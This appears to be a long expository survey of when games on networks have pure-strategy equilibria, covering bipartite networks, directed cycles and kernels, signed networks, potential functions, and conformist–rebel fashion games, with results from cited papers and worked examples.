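| Network | Two groups | Pure equilibria of the best-shot game | Does every two-action substitutes game have a pure equilibrium? |
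|---|---|---|---|
| Star | The centre and the end players | 2: the centre alone, or all the end players | Yes |
| Square | Opposite corners | 2: either pair of opposite corners | Yes |
| Five-cycle | None | 5: any two players who are not linked | No |
| Complete network of n players, n ≥ 3 | None | n: any one player | No |

With the unequal payoffs from the triangle, each player on a square or a five-cycle again wants to do the opposite of its predecessor. On the square, if player 1 acts, then player 2 is idle, player 3 acts and player 4 is idle, so acting is player 1's best response. On the five-cycle, player 5 would also act, so player 1 should be idle. The same reasoning applies with the actions reversed, so the square has two pure-strategy equilibria and the five-cycle has none.

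In a complete network, where everyone is linked to everyone else, any three players form a triangle. But a game without a pure equilibrium on such a network requires players to care which of the others act. Suppose instead that each player cares only about how many do, and acts when fewer than t others act, where t can differ between players. List the players from the highest t to the lowest, and let m be the last position at which t is at least m. Then there is an equilibrium in which the first m players act. Each of them sees m − 1 others acting, which is below their t, and everyone further down sees m, which is not below theirs. With thresholds of 4, 3, 3, 1 and 1, the first three players act. (If every t is 0, nobody does.)

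So the theorem is most useful for guaranteeing a pure-strategy equilibrium when the network is bipartite, as with links between buyers and sellers or between workers and firms. Friendship networks usually contain triangles, because friends of the same person often know each other, so one has to look at the payoffs to tell whether an equilibrium exists.

### Following the direction of influence

Neary's condition ignores the direction of influence. When the directions are known, a weaker condition is enough, because only directed cycles matter. These are loops in which each player influences the next.

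Consider three towns on a river, each deciding whether to clean the water for itself and everyone downstream. The top town affects the other two, and the middle town affects the bottom one. The links form a triangle, but influence runs only downstream. The towns can therefore decide in order from top to bottom, and the result is an equilibrium.

*Public Goods Provision in Directed Networks* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies public goods whose benefits run one way, such as river clean-up. Players may contribute any amount, but the paper focuses on equilibria in which each player contributes either a fixed amount or nothing. These correspond to the pure equilibria of a best-shot game with one-way links. In such an equilibrium, the contributors form what graph theorists call a kernel, meaning that no contributor benefits from another and everyone else benefits from at least one contributor.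 *More on discrete convexity* (2023) traces the definition of a kernel to Charles Bouton's 1901 work on the game of Nim.

Moses Richardson proved in 1946 that a directed network has a kernel if it has no directed cycle of odd length. A one-way cycle with an even number of players has two kernels, each made up of every second player, while one with an odd number of players has none. *An introduction to graph theory* (2023) notes that a network with an odd cycle can still have a kernel.

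The same condition guarantees a pure equilibrium in every two-action substitutes game, and renaming again gives a proof. We group the players into blocks, with two players in the same block if each can affect the other, directly or through a chain. Influence that leaves a block never returns to it, so we can order the blocks so that each is affected only by earlier ones. A block with no odd directed cycle also has no odd cycle when link directions are ignored, so it is bipartite. We can therefore use renaming to find an equilibrium for the first block, hold its actions fixed, and move on to the next.

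Adding a link to a one-way triangle can also create an equilibrium. Suppose player 2 benefits from player 1's contribution, player 3 from player 2's and player 1 from player 3's. This network has no kernel. Huang and colleagues show that if player 1 also benefits from player 2's contribution, there is an equilibrium in which player 2 alone contributes. They cite Pierre Duchet's more general 1980 result that a kernel exists if every odd directed cycle has at least two links that run both ways.

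Huang and colleagues cite a 1990 proof that, if each possible one-way link is present with the same fixed probability, the probability that a kernel exists approaches 1 as the number of players grows. Such networks contain many odd directed cycles unless they have no links. But the proof covers only best-shot incentives, whereas Neary's counterexamples use other payoffs. It also assumes that the average number of links per player grows with the network, which is not true of many real networks.

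### More than two actions

Neary notes that the renaming argument also works when players have more than two actions, provided that each player's actions can be ranked from lowest to highest. We reverse the ranking for everyone in one group instead of swapping two names. This turns decreasing differences into increasing differences on every link. A pure equilibrium then exists if each player has finitely many actions. With infinitely many, the payoffs and action sets must also meet the other conditions that Milgrom and Roberts set out.

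The two firms from the start of the section show how this changes the climb. Quantities range from 0 to 5, and the ranking is reversed for firm 2, so its "lowest" action is to produce 5. Firm 1's quantity goes from 0 to 2.5, stays there for a round, and then rises to 3.125. Firm 2's quantity stays at 5 for a round, falls to 3.75, and stays there for another round. Both quantities approach 10/3, now without ever changing direction. With three firms in one market, no such reversal works, because each firm competes with the other two.

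### Networks with positive and negative links

Some networks contain both kinds of incentive. Vanelli, Arditti and colleagues (2025), in *On Signed Network Games with Binary Actions*, give each link a weight, which is positive if a player wants to match the neighbour and negative if the player wants to differ. Actions are +1 and −1, and player i's payoff is

u_i(x) = h_i x_i + x_i Σ_j W_ij x_j

Here h_i is player i's own bias towards +1, and W_ij is the weight that i places on j. W_ij and W_ji can differ, even in sign.

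A network is structurally balanced if its players split into two groups, one of which may be empty, with no negative weights within a group and no positive weights between them. Renaming the actions of one group reverses the signs of the weights between groups and leaves those within groups unchanged. All the weights are then positive or zero, so the game has strategic complements and a pure equilibrium exists. Vanelli and colleagues show that such a renaming is possible only if the network is balanced. If all the weights are negative, balance means that the network is bipartite.

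Suppose three firms each choose between two software programs. Firms 1 and 2 are partners who want to use the same program, while firm 3 is a rival, and it and the partners want to differ from each other. The three firms form a triangle, but swapping the names of firm 3's two actions makes every weight positive, so an equilibrium exists whatever the firms' biases and however strong each effect is. Without biases, it is an equilibrium for the partners to choose one program and the rival the other.

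If the two directions of each link have the same sign, a network with mixed signs is balanced exactly when every cycle has an even number of negative links. A triangle with two negative links is balanced, and a square with one is not. As before, a game on an unbalanced network can lack a pure equilibrium but does not have to.

A similar result for one-way influence comes from the study of Boolean networks, which biologists use to model genes that switch each other on and off. Richard (2015), in *Fixed points and connections between positive and negative cycles in Boolean networks*, calls a directed cycle negative if it has an odd number of negative links. He derives from earlier work by Aracena that a network with no negative directed cycle always has a fixed point, a state in which no component changes. If each component is a player choosing a best response, a fixed point is a pure equilibrium.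 In a substitutes game every link is negative, so the negative cycles are those of odd length. Matching pennies has one positive link and one negative link, which form a negative cycle of length two.

Richard includes a link only if it can change what a component does. In Neary's triangle, the successors' effects are too weak to change anyone's decision, so only a one-way negative cycle remains. Richard also proves that a network with a negative cycle can still have a fixed point if a suitable positive cycle meets the negative one. This explains why the triangle gained an equilibrium when player 2's effect on player 1 was strengthened. Players 1 and 2 can then change each other's decisions, and the two negative links between them form a positive cycle.

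## Reciprocal influence and potential functions

Neary's counterexamples on odd cycles rely on players who affect each other unequally. If linked players affect each other equally, a threshold game of strategic substitutes has a pure equilibrium on every network, including those with odd cycles. The proof uses a function of the whole profile that rises whenever one player gains by switching actions. Nobody can gain by switching from a profile that maximizes this function, so that profile is an equilibrium. Neither climbing from the lowest profile nor renaming actions can prove this result.

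Economists call such a function a potential function, or a potential. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley set out the theory in a 1996 article.

### Exact, weighted and best-response potentials

Let P assign a number to every profile, and write x_−i for the actions of everyone except player i. P is an exact potential if, for every player i and any two of its actions a and b,

u_i(a, x_−i) − u_i(b, x_−i) = P(a, x_−i) − P(b, x_−i)

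In a market with three firms, suppose firm i produces q_i and earns q_i(10 − q_1 − q_2 − q_3). This game has the exact potential

P = 10(q_1 + q_2 + q_3) − q_1² − q_2² − q_3² − q_1q_2 − q_1q_3 − q_2q_3

The terms of P that contain q_1 add up to firm 1's profit, and the other terms stay the same when only firm 1 changes its quantity. P therefore changes by the same amount as firm 1's profit, and the same is true for the other two firms.

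With a weighted potential P, each player i has a positive scale factor w_i, and when that player alone changes its action, its payoff changes by w_i times the change in P. If firm 1 counts its profit in cents and the others count theirs in dollars, P is still a weighted potential, with w_1 = 100 and w_2 = w_3 = 1.

Voorneveld (2000), in *Best-response potential games*, introduced a weaker notion of potential. A function P is a best-response potential if, for every player i and whatever the others do, the actions of player i that maximise i's payoff are exactly those that maximise P. The payoff and P may rank the player's other actions differently. Every exact potential is a weighted potential, and every weighted potential is a best-response potential.

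A finite game with any of these potentials has a pure equilibrium. P reaches its maximum at some profile because there are finitely many profiles. At that profile, each player's action maximises P given the others' actions and is therefore a best response. By the same reasoning, the pure equilibria are exactly the profiles from which no single player can raise P by changing its own action, even if P is higher at some other profile.

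Matching pennies has no potential. Each of the four switches in its loop benefits the player who makes it, so each would have to raise P, but the fourth returns P to its starting value. Bayer, Kozics and Szőke (2022), in *Best-response dynamics in directed network games*, report that Voorneveld also proved the converse, that every finite game whose best responses never loop has a best-response potential.

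### A potential for threshold games

Suppose that player i acts if at most t_i of its neighbours act and stays idle otherwise. Thresholds may differ, but every player counts its neighbours equally and every link runs both ways. With x_i = 1 if player i acts and 0 if not, let

P(x) = Σ_i (t_i + ½)·x_i − (number of links between acting players)

To check that this is a potential, suppose player i is idle and n_i of its neighbours act. If player i starts to act, the sum rises by t_i + ½ and the number of links between acting players rises by n_i. P therefore changes by

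t_i + ½ − n_i

Both t_i and n_i are whole numbers, so the change is at least ½ if n_i ≤ t_i and at most −½ if n_i > t_i. Starting raises P exactly when player i wants to start. Stopping reverses the sign of the change, so it raises P exactly when the player wants to stop. P is therefore a best-response potential, and a pure equilibrium exists.

This argument holds for a network of any shape, but it requires reciprocal influence. P falls by 1 for each link between two acting players, regardless of which one started last, so the two players must discourage each other equally.

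The players' payoffs need not be reciprocal as long as their best responses fit the thresholds. In the best-shot game on the row of three, every threshold is 0. When player 3 acts, player 2's gain from acting stays at −c if player 1 also starts to act, but player 1's gain falls by 1 if player 2 starts. These two effects would be equal under an exact potential, because both would be the same combination of four values of P, and proportional under a weighted potential. The best-shot game therefore has neither kind of potential, but P still identifies every best response.

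Klimm and Stahlberg (2023), in *Complexity of equilibria in binary public goods games on undirected graphs*, reach the same result through congestion games. In a congestion game, players choose sets of resources, and the cost of each resource depends on how many players use it. An idle player uses a private resource that costs t_i + ½. An acting player uses all of its links, and each link costs 1 if the player at the other end also uses it and 0 otherwise. Acting therefore costs n_i, which is less than t_i + ½ exactly when n_i ≤ t_i. Robert Rosenthal showed in 1973 that every congestion game has a pure equilibrium. For games in which all players share one threshold, earlier proofs covered only thresholds of 0 and 1.

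Reciprocal links are not enough if a player's willingness to act can fall and then rise again. Klimm and Stahlberg study players who act if none or exactly two of their neighbours act. Take a triangle, and for each of its sides add an outer player linked to the two players on that side. This network of six players has no pure equilibrium:

- If nobody in the triangle acts, all three outer players act. Each triangle player then has two acting neighbours and wants to act.
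- If one triangle player acts, so does the outer player who is not linked to it. The other two triangle players then have two acting neighbours each and want to act.
- If two triangle players act, the third has exactly two acting neighbours and wants to join them.
- If all three act, so do all the outer players. Each triangle player then has four acting neighbours and wants to stop.

### The triangle with equal influence

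The triangle has a pure equilibrium once its players treat both neighbours alike. Suppose each player acts only if neither neighbour does, so that every threshold is 0. P then depends only on the number of players who act:

| Players acting | Sum of t_i + ½ | Links between them | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1½ | 3 | −1½ |

P peaks only at the three profiles in which exactly one player acts, so these are the game's pure equilibria. At each of them, P falls by ½ if that player stops or another joins. If each player instead tolerates one acting neighbour, P equals 0, 1½, 2 and 1½ when zero, one, two and three players act, and the three equilibria are the profiles in which two players act.

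### Best-shot games and independent sets

When all thresholds are 0, the players who act in an equilibrium form a kernel, as they do in best-shot games with one-way links. When every link runs both ways, a kernel is a maximal independent set, meaning a group in which no two players are linked and every player outside it is linked to someone in it. Every such group gives an equilibrium.

A second way to prove that an equilibrium exists is to go through the players in any order and let each one act unless a neighbour already does. On a five-cycle with players in numerical order, players 1 and 3 act, and players 2, 4 and 5 do not.

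Maximal independent sets also appear when players can contribute any amount. Klimm and Stahlberg summarise a 2007 model by Yann Bramoullé and Rachel Kranton in which a player who contributes s, and whose neighbours contribute S in total, receives b(s + S) − cs. Each extra unit adds less to the benefit b than the one before. Let e be the amount at which one more unit is worth its cost c. A player contributes enough to bring the total up to e, or nothing if the neighbours already provide that much. Bramoullé and Kranton showed that there is always a "specialized" equilibrium, in which every player contributes either e or nothing. The contributors in such an equilibrium form a maximal independent set, because two neighbouring contributors would each cut back, and a player with no contributing neighbour would contribute e.

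The equilibrium that maximizes P can be the worst one for the players as a group. In a best-shot equilibrium, no two players who act are linked, so P equals half the number of players who act. Every player receives the benefit of 1 in every equilibrium, so equilibria differ only in total cost. In the row of three, P is 1 when the end players act and ½ when player 2 acts alone, although the second equilibrium's total cost is half as large.

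### Rebels and cuts

A network made up only of rebels has an exact potential if each rebel's payoff is the number of neighbours who choose the other action. The potential is the size of the cut, which is the set of links between players who choose different actions. Suppose a player has s neighbours with the same action and d with the other. If the player switches, its payoff changes by s − d. The cut gains the player's links to the s neighbours and loses its links to the d neighbours, so the cut's size also changes by s − d.

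The pure equilibria are therefore the locally maximal cuts, that is, the cuts that no single player can enlarge by switching actions. On a triangle, a cut contains at most two of the three links. All six profiles in which both actions occur reach this maximum, so they are all equilibria.

A locally maximal cut need not be the largest one. On a square, if every pair of neighbours chooses different actions, all four links are in the cut. If two adjacent players act and the other two do not, the cut has only two links. But each player has one neighbour with the same action and one with the other, so nobody gains by switching.

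In a network of conformists, the number of links outside the cut is a potential for the same reason.

### Unequal influence

Suppose that player i's gain from acting is

D_i = c_i − Σ_j w_ij x_j

where w_ij is the amount by which neighbour j's action lowers it. If w_ij = w_ji on every link, the earlier check shows that Σ_i c_i x_i − Σ_links w_ij x_i x_j is a potential. Some of the weights may be negative, which means that the two players encourage each other. Reciprocal influence therefore guarantees a pure equilibrium even on unbalanced signed networks, where renaming does not help.

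Some games with unequal weights reduce to this case. If we multiply player i's payoff by a positive number d_i, its best responses stay the same and its weights become d_i w_ij. The new weights are reciprocal if d_i w_ij = d_j w_ji on every link. To find suitable numbers, start with d_1 = 1 and work outwards along the links, setting

d_j = d_i · w_ij / w_ji

This works only if influence on each link is mutual and has the same sign in both directions, since otherwise d_j is undefined or not positive. Different routes to a player must also give it the same number. On a triangle, the route from player 1 through players 2 and 3 and back returns d_1 = 1 only if

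w_12 · w_23 · w_31 = w_13 · w_32 · w_21

Bayer and colleagues prove that weights can be rescaled to symmetry exactly when links are mutual, signs agree and the product of the weights around every cycle is the same in both directions. This is the same condition on the weights as here, but in their model players choose amounts from a continuous range, and the rescaling changes the unit in which each player measures its action. Their games have a pure equilibrium whatever the weights, and Bayer and colleagues use the potential to show that players reach one. In a two-action game, the potential establishes that an equilibrium exists.

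In the asymmetric triangle without a pure equilibrium, a predecessor's action lowers a player's gain by 2 and a successor's lowers it by 1. The product of the weights is 2 · 2 · 2 = 8 in one direction and 1 · 1 · 1 = 1 in the other, so no rescaling makes the weights reciprocal. Bayer and colleagues use a family of triangles, including one with these weights, as an example of networks on which best responses can cycle.

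Equal products do not require equal weights. Suppose three firms of sizes 1, 2 and 3 each gain 2.5 from entering a market if nobody else does, and an entrant lowers each rival's gain by the entrant's own size:

D_1 = 2.5 − 2x_2 − 3x_3
D_2 = 2.5 − x_1 − 3x_3
D_3 = 2.5 − x_1 − 2x_2

Both products are 6. Multiplying each firm's payoff by its size makes the weights reciprocal and gives the potential

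P = 2.5x_1 + 5x_2 + 7.5x_3 − 2x_1x_2 − 3x_1x_3 − 6x_2x_3

P has two peaks, 7.5 when only the largest firm enters and 5.5 when the two smaller firms enter, and both profiles are equilibria. The same rescaling works on any network in which j's effect on i is j's size times a symmetric measure of closeness between i and j.

Bayer and colleagues interpret the condition through the ratio w_ij / w_ji, which they call the relative importance of a link. If the link between players 1 and 2 matters twice as much to player 1 as to player 2, and the link between players 2 and 3 matters three times as much to player 2 as to player 3, then a link between players 1 and 3 must matter six times as much to player 1 as to player 3. The condition implies a common ranking of players by how much their actions matter to others.

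Equal products are sufficient for a pure equilibrium but not necessary. Strengthening player 2's effect on player 1 gave the asymmetric triangle an equilibrium, even though the products are then 8 and 2. The three towns on a river also have an equilibrium, although they fail the condition because their links run one way.

### More than two actions

The threshold potential extends to larger sets of actions if each player responds only to a total. Suppose players choose whole numbers, player i's best response depends only on z_i, the sum of its neighbours' actions, and this best response never rises when z_i does. Let T_i(s) be the cut-off for the s-th unit: player i wants at least s units when z_i is below T_i(s) and fewer when it is above. Each further unit needs a total at least as low as the one before, so the cut-offs never rise with s. Let

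P(x) = Σ_i [T_i(1) + … + T_i(x_i)] − Σ_links x_i x_j

When player i adds its s-th unit, P changes by T_i(s) − z_i. P therefore rises with each unit until player i reaches its best response and falls after that. With two actions, the only cut-off is T_i(1) = t_i + ½, and P reduces to the threshold potential.

Suppose the three firms in the market can produce only whole units. When its rivals produce z in total, a firm's s-th unit adds 11 − 2s − z to its profit, so the cut-offs for z are 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The potential P is highest when the firms produce 3, 3 and 2 units or 3, 2 and 2, in any order. These six profiles are the pure equilibria. Reversing the order of actions could not have established this.

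Dubey, Haimanko and Zapechelnyuk prove a much more general result in *Strategic complements and substitutes, and potential games*. Games of strategic substitutes or strategic complements have what they call a pseudo-potential if players respond to an aggregate of the others' actions. A player who maximises the pseudo-potential always plays a best response, though some best responses may not maximise it. This is enough to prove that a pure-strategy equilibrium exists. The result covers quantity competition with indivisible units, where the usual proofs for continuous actions fail because firms can choose only whole numbers of units.

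The aggregate need not be a sum. Jensen, in *Aggregative games and best-reply potentials*, gives conditions under which a game has a best-response potential. They cover, for example, payoffs that depend on a player's own action and a combination of the mean and variance of everyone's actions, and they do not require payoffs to be quasiconcave. Zenou and Zhou, in *Network Games Made Simple*, rewrite the equations that define an equilibrium to find best-response potentials for many existing network models, including some in which best responses are not linear in neighbours' actions.

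All these results restrict how players combine their neighbours' actions. In the asymmetric triangle, each player responds to a weighted sum of these actions, but the two players on a link give it different weights, and no single term in P can represent both weights.

### How plausible reciprocity is

Influence is reciprocal in most network models, which Bayer and colleagues attribute to convenience or convention. They describe three kinds of relationship in which it is not. Influence can run one way, as between cities along a river. It can help one side and hurt the other, as when a criminal organisation extorts money from a small business. It can also have the same sign but different strengths, as between a monopolist and a buyer. They argue that predictions from models with reciprocal links are justified only where researchers have shown the actual relationships to be reciprocal.

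In threshold games, the potential requires only that neighbours count each other and that each player gives every neighbour the same weight. Neighbours can have different costs, benefits and thresholds. For example, a household that would lose a lot in a flood and one that would lose little can both decide whether to maintain a shared drain by counting how many neighbours already do so. The assumption is plausible when a link represents something two players share, such as a border or a market. It is less plausible when a link represents attention, since a well-known person may have many followers and watch few of them.

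With general weights, the condition on products is harder to meet. A single link that departs from the common ranking violates it, and weights estimated from data will almost never satisfy it exactly. But a small violation does not necessarily remove an equilibrium. If every player strictly prefers its equilibrium action, it will still do so after a small enough change in the weights. In the triangle where each player gains 1.5 from acting alone, all three profiles with a single actor are equilibria as long as every effect is greater than 1.5, however unequal the effects are. In the asymmetric triangle, the successors' effects are 1, which is below this threshold.

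## Networks that mix players who match with players who differ

A conformist and a rebel who are linked only to each other play matching pennies, which has no pure-strategy equilibrium. Reciprocity doesn't remove the conflict, because the players' effects on each other have opposite signs. Renaming one player's actions doesn't remove it either, because this turns the conformist into a rebel and the rebel into a conformist, leaving one of each.

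In a larger network, the pair's other neighbours may or may not resolve the conflict. Economists call a network of conformists and rebels a fashion game, because some people wear what those around them wear and others avoid it. Matthew Jackson described the game in 2008. Adding stubborn players lets the model represent many other two-action games.

### Replacing thresholds with stubborn neighbours

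Cao and colleagues prove that one can convert any two-action game with player-specific payoff matrices into a game with only conformists, rebels and stubborn players. The conversion gives each coordinator and anti-coordinator extra neighbours who never change their actions, which moves that player's threshold to one half.

Suppose a coordinator has n neighbours and acts when more than K of them act, where K is a whole number. If n − 2K − 1 is positive, we add that many neighbours who always act. If it is negative, we add 2K + 1 − n neighbours who never act. The coordinator then wants to act exactly when most of its neighbours do.

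In the coordination game with a critical share of one third, a player with five neighbours acts once two of them do. Here K is 1, so the player receives two new neighbours who always act. If two of the original five act, four of the seven neighbours now act, which is a majority. If only one does, three of the seven act, which is a minority.

The same additions turn an anti-coordinator into a rebel. If a player is indifferent when exactly T neighbours act, a difference of n − 2T preserves the tie. Each new neighbour has only one link, so it affects nobody else. The original players therefore have the same equilibria as before, and if they revise their actions in the same order, they make the same moves. The conversion works only when players have two actions, and it doesn't change the number of links between players who match and players who differ.

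### Three conditions that guarantee an equilibrium

Cao and colleagues prove that a game with conformists, rebels and stubborn players has a pure equilibrium if any one of these conditions holds:

- No conformist is linked to a rebel.
- For one of the two actions, every conformist has at least half its neighbours among conformists and players stubbornly fixed on that action.
- The rebels can form an acting group and an idle group such that every rebel has at least half its neighbours among rebels in the other group and stubborn players who share the other group's action.

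If no conformist is linked to a rebel, linked players always agree on whether their actions should match. A link between conformists is satisfied if their actions match, and a link between rebels is satisfied if their actions differ. As in networks of only conformists or only rebels, the total number of satisfied links is an exact potential, so a pure equilibrium exists.

For example, a network could have five players in a row: two conformists, a stubborn player who always acts, and two rebels, in that order. In one equilibrium, both conformists act, the rebel beside the stubborn player is idle, and the last rebel acts, so each conformist matches all of its neighbors and each rebel differs from all of its neighbors.

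If the conformists have enough support from each other and from stubborn players, we can have every conformist choose the supported action. Each then matches at least half its neighbours whatever the rebels do, so none gains by switching. We can therefore treat the conformists as stubborn, which leaves a game with only rebels and stubborn players. The argument about satisfied links shows that this game has an equilibrium.

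The smallest example with a conflicting link is a row of two conformists followed by a rebel. It is an equilibrium for both conformists to act and the rebel to stay idle. The middle conformist matches one neighbour and differs from the other, so it has no reason to switch. Adding a second conformist to the original pair is therefore enough to produce a pure-strategy equilibrium.

The supporting stubborn players must all take the same action. For example, if a conformist's three neighbours are a rebel, a player who always acts and a player who never does, the two stubborn players cancel each other out and the conformist copies the rebel.

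Under the condition on rebels, we instead fix the rebels' actions first. One group of rebels acts and the other stays idle, which leaves every rebel content whatever the conformists do. With those actions fixed, the game among the conformists also has an equilibrium. In a row of two rebels and a conformist, for instance, the rebels choose different actions and the conformist copies the rebel beside it.

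Odd cycles can prevent the rebels from splitting in this way. If four rebels form a square and each is also linked to its own conformist, there is an equilibrium in which the rebels alternate around the square and the conformists copy them. Each rebel then differs from two of its three neighbours. If three rebels with their own conformists form a triangle instead, at least two of the rebels must choose the same action. Each conformist copies its rebel in equilibrium, so each of those two rebels would match at least two of its three neighbours and want to switch. This network therefore has no pure equilibrium.

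Boyu Zhang and colleagues proved the two support conditions for the fashion game in 2018. Cao and colleagues add stubborn players and, through the conversion, individual thresholds, so that each player needs support from its own critical share of neighbours instead of from half. For example, if a coordinator acts once a third of its neighbours act, it needs only a third of them to be coordinators or players who always act, provided that every other coordinator also has enough support for acting.

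### Cohesive cores

These conditions apply to networks with two-way links and require every conformist, or every rebel, to have support. Vanelli and colleagues show that in their signed network games, where links may be one-way, one cohesive group can be enough for a pure-strategy equilibrium to exist.

Choose a group of players, the core, whose members place no negative weight on each other. For a member i, let I_i be the total weight it places on other members and O_i the total weight it places on outsiders, ignoring signs. Actions are +1 and −1, and h_i is the member's own bias towards +1. The core is cohesive for action a if every member satisfies

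I_i + a·h_i ≥ O_i

If the whole core chooses a, the left side measures how strongly member i wants to keep that action, and the right side is the strongest push the outsiders could give against it. The inequality therefore ensures that no member has a reason to switch, whatever the outsiders do. If the outsiders have an equilibrium among themselves while the core is fixed on a, the whole game has one too. The outsiders have such an equilibrium whenever the links among them are reciprocal or form a structurally balanced network. Without biases, the inequality means that each core member places at least half its weight on the core, which is Morris's cohesion at a level of one half.

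For example, suppose three conformists form a triangle, and one of them is also linked to a rebel. Each conformist's links have a total weight of 2 inside the triangle and at most 1 outside it. The three conformists can therefore agree on either action, and none of them gains by switching whatever the rebel does, even if the rebel belongs to a large network of other rebels.

The requirement on outsiders can fail. If the outsiders form Neary's triangle and the core does not affect them, they have no equilibrium, no matter how cohesive the core is.

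Vanelli and colleagues also allow the core to be structurally balanced, with two opposed camps. Renaming one camp's actions turns this into the previous case. If the same inequality holds after the renaming, there is an equilibrium in which the camps choose opposite actions.

A cohesive core ensures that an equilibrium exists, but players may never reach one. In an eight-player example from Vanelli and colleagues, seven players want to match, and all seven agree in every equilibrium. Six of them form two groups of three, and each group ignores everyone outside it. If each group starts in agreement but the two groups start on opposite actions, neither group ever changes, so the players never reach an equilibrium.

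To rule out such cases, they require the core to be indecomposable. This means that however its members are split between the two actions, at least one must want to switch, even if all the outsiders that member listens to favour its current action. The triangle of conformists meets this condition, but two triangles joined by a single link do not, because each triangle can keep its own action. If the core is indecomposable and each member's inside weight strictly exceeds its outside weight plus the size of its bias, then from any starting profile some sequence of best responses brings the core to agreement.

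### Links only between conformists and rebels

None of the three conditions for two-way networks is necessary. If two conformists and two rebels alternate around a square, no player has a neighbour of the same type, so all three conditions fail. There is still an equilibrium in which one conformist and one rebel act and the other two stay idle, because each player then has one acting and one idle neighbour.

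When every link joins a conformist to a rebel, every equilibrium has this even split. A link matches if the players at its two ends choose the same action. In equilibrium, each conformist matches at least half its neighbours, and every link has exactly one conformist, so at least half of all links match. Each rebel matches at most half its neighbours, and every link has exactly one rebel, so at most half of all links match. Exactly half must therefore match, which is possible only if every player's neighbours split evenly between the two actions.

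Every player must then have an even number of neighbours. The original pair fails because each player has only one neighbour. But an even number is not always enough. On a hexagon with alternating types, each conformist is between two rebels who must choose different actions. All three rebels would have to choose different actions, but there are only two.

The two-action result comes from Boyu Zhang's work on the fashion game. *Equilibria in heterogeneous multi-strategy network games* extends it to m actions, where conformists choose an action that is most common among their neighbours and rebels choose one that is least common. In equilibrium, each player's neighbours must split evenly across all m actions. If every conformist is linked to every rebel, an equilibrium exists exactly when m divides both the number of conformists and the number of rebels.

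Adding actions can eliminate a pure equilibrium. The alternating square has none with three actions. A rebel with two neighbours can then always choose an action that neither of them uses, so a conformist surrounded by such rebels never gets a match. On a line or ring with at least three actions, a pure equilibrium exists exactly when every conformist has a neighbour who is a conformist or a stubborn player.

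In a complete network, whether an equilibrium exists depends on how many players of each type there are. Suppose there are two actions, c conformists (at least one) and r rebels, and let g be the difference between the numbers of stubborn players fixed on each action. An equilibrium exists if c + g exceeds r or if the total number of players is odd. With two conformists and two rebels, there is no equilibrium, but adding a third conformist creates one.

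### A pair that cannot settle

A conformist and a rebel can also play matching pennies inside a much larger network. Suppose all their other neighbours are stubborn, and exactly half of each player's stubborn neighbours act. The stubborn neighbours cancel out, so the conformist wants to match the rebel and the rebel wants to differ from the conformist. The network then has no pure equilibrium, whatever everyone else does.

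Cao and colleagues use a version with four players. The rebel is linked to the conformist, a player who always acts and a player who never acts. The conformist has no other neighbour. The two stubborn players may have many other links, so the four need not be isolated from the rest of the network.

Such pairs almost certainly appear somewhere in a sufficiently large sparse random network. *Equilibria in heterogeneous multi-strategy network games* proves that the probability of a pure equilibrium tends to zero as the number of players n grows. With two actions, its assumptions are:

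- The average squared number of neighbours stays bounded as the network grows.
- The number of links joining two players who each have an odd number of neighbours, below some fixed limit, is at least a fixed multiple of n.
- Chance determines each player's type, independently of the network and of the other players' types, and every type has a positive probability.

Each link described in the second assumption has at least some fixed probability of joining an unsettled pair, so the expected number of such pairs grows in proportion to n. Links in distant parts of the network have independent outcomes, and the bound on squared numbers of neighbours limits how many links have overlapping neighbourhoods, so the variance of the number of unsettled pairs grows no faster than n. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its average, the probability of no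 unsettled pair is at most a constant divided by n.

The simplest unsettled pair is a conformist and a rebel with no other neighbours. A large sparse random network contains many isolated pairs, which are enough to prove the theorem. Pairs with stubborn neighbours can also be unsettled, so the problem does not depend on isolation.

The random assignment of types matters more. If conformists associate mainly with other conformists, they may meet the support condition, which guarantees an equilibrium. One simulated network of 1,000 players from Cao and colleagues, in which half of the conformists' links lead to other conformists and a tenth lead to rebels, has pure equilibria. The theorem also doesn't cover networks in which the average number of neighbours keeps growing with the population.

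### How large the network must be

The theorem concerns the limit, and that limit can be far away. Suppose the four types (conformists, rebels and the two kinds of stubborn player) are equally common and players have d neighbours on average. About nd/16 links then join a conformist to a rebel. Let q be the probability that a player at one end of such a link has no other conformist or rebel neighbours and equal numbers of the two kinds of stubborn neighbour. In a large sparse random network,

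q ≈ e^(−d) · Σ_k (d/4)^(2k) / (k!)²

where k runs over 0, 1, 2 and so on. Both ends must meet this condition, so the expected number of unsettled pairs is about (nd/16)·q². With 1,000 players, this is about 0.4 pairs for d = 4, 0.007 for d = 8 and 0.000002 for d = 16.

Cao and colleagues simulate networks of 100 to 1,000 players with these three average numbers of neighbours and equal shares of the four types. They estimate that the probability of a pure equilibrium is close to zero in networks of about 800 players or more. For d = 8 and d = 16, the pairs in the theorem are far too rare to explain this result.

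One possible explanation is that conflicts involving more players rule out equilibria well before isolated or cancelled pairs become common. Another is that equilibria exist but the simulations miss them. Cao and colleagues start each game from three random profiles and count an equilibrium only if players, revising one at a time, settle within 1,000n steps. *Equilibria in heterogeneous multi-strategy network games* uses ten starting profiles, reports a similar decline for three actions, and notes that this method gives only a lower bound on how often equilibria exist. The simulations are therefore good evidence that players often fail to settle, but weaker evidence that no equilibrium exists.

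### How much of the network keeps changing

A single unsettled pair rules out an exact equilibrium, even if the other 999,998 players in a network of a million are playing best responses that never change. The conformist and the rebel in the pair have no other neighbours who respond to them, so their switching need not spread. With d = 4 and equal shares of the four types, fewer than one player in a thousand belongs to the pairs in the theorem. Other conflicts may unsettle more players, but the theorem gives no estimate of how many.

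To study the population as a whole, Cao and colleagues approximate how the shares of acting conformists and acting rebels change over time. They treat every conformist as having the average conformist's mix of neighbours, and do the same for rebels. Let x_C and x_R be the shares of conformists and rebels who act. Let h_CC, h_CR and h_CS be the shares of conformists' links that lead to conformists, to rebels and to players who always act. More conformists start to act when

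h_CC·x_C + h_CR·x_R + h_CS > ½

Rebels respond to the corresponding sum for their own links, but in the opposite direction.

The outcome depends on how many links join conformists to rebels. Let L_CC, L_RR and L_CR be the numbers of links between two conformists, between two rebels, and between a conformist and a rebel. If L_CR is less than 2√(L_CC·L_RR), the approximation has stable outcomes in which all conformists choose the same action. If L_CR is larger, there may be a balance point at which both types are split between the actions. The shares of each type choosing each action settle there if rebels have a larger proportion of their links within their own type than conformists do. If conformists have the larger proportion, the shares can cycle indefinitely.

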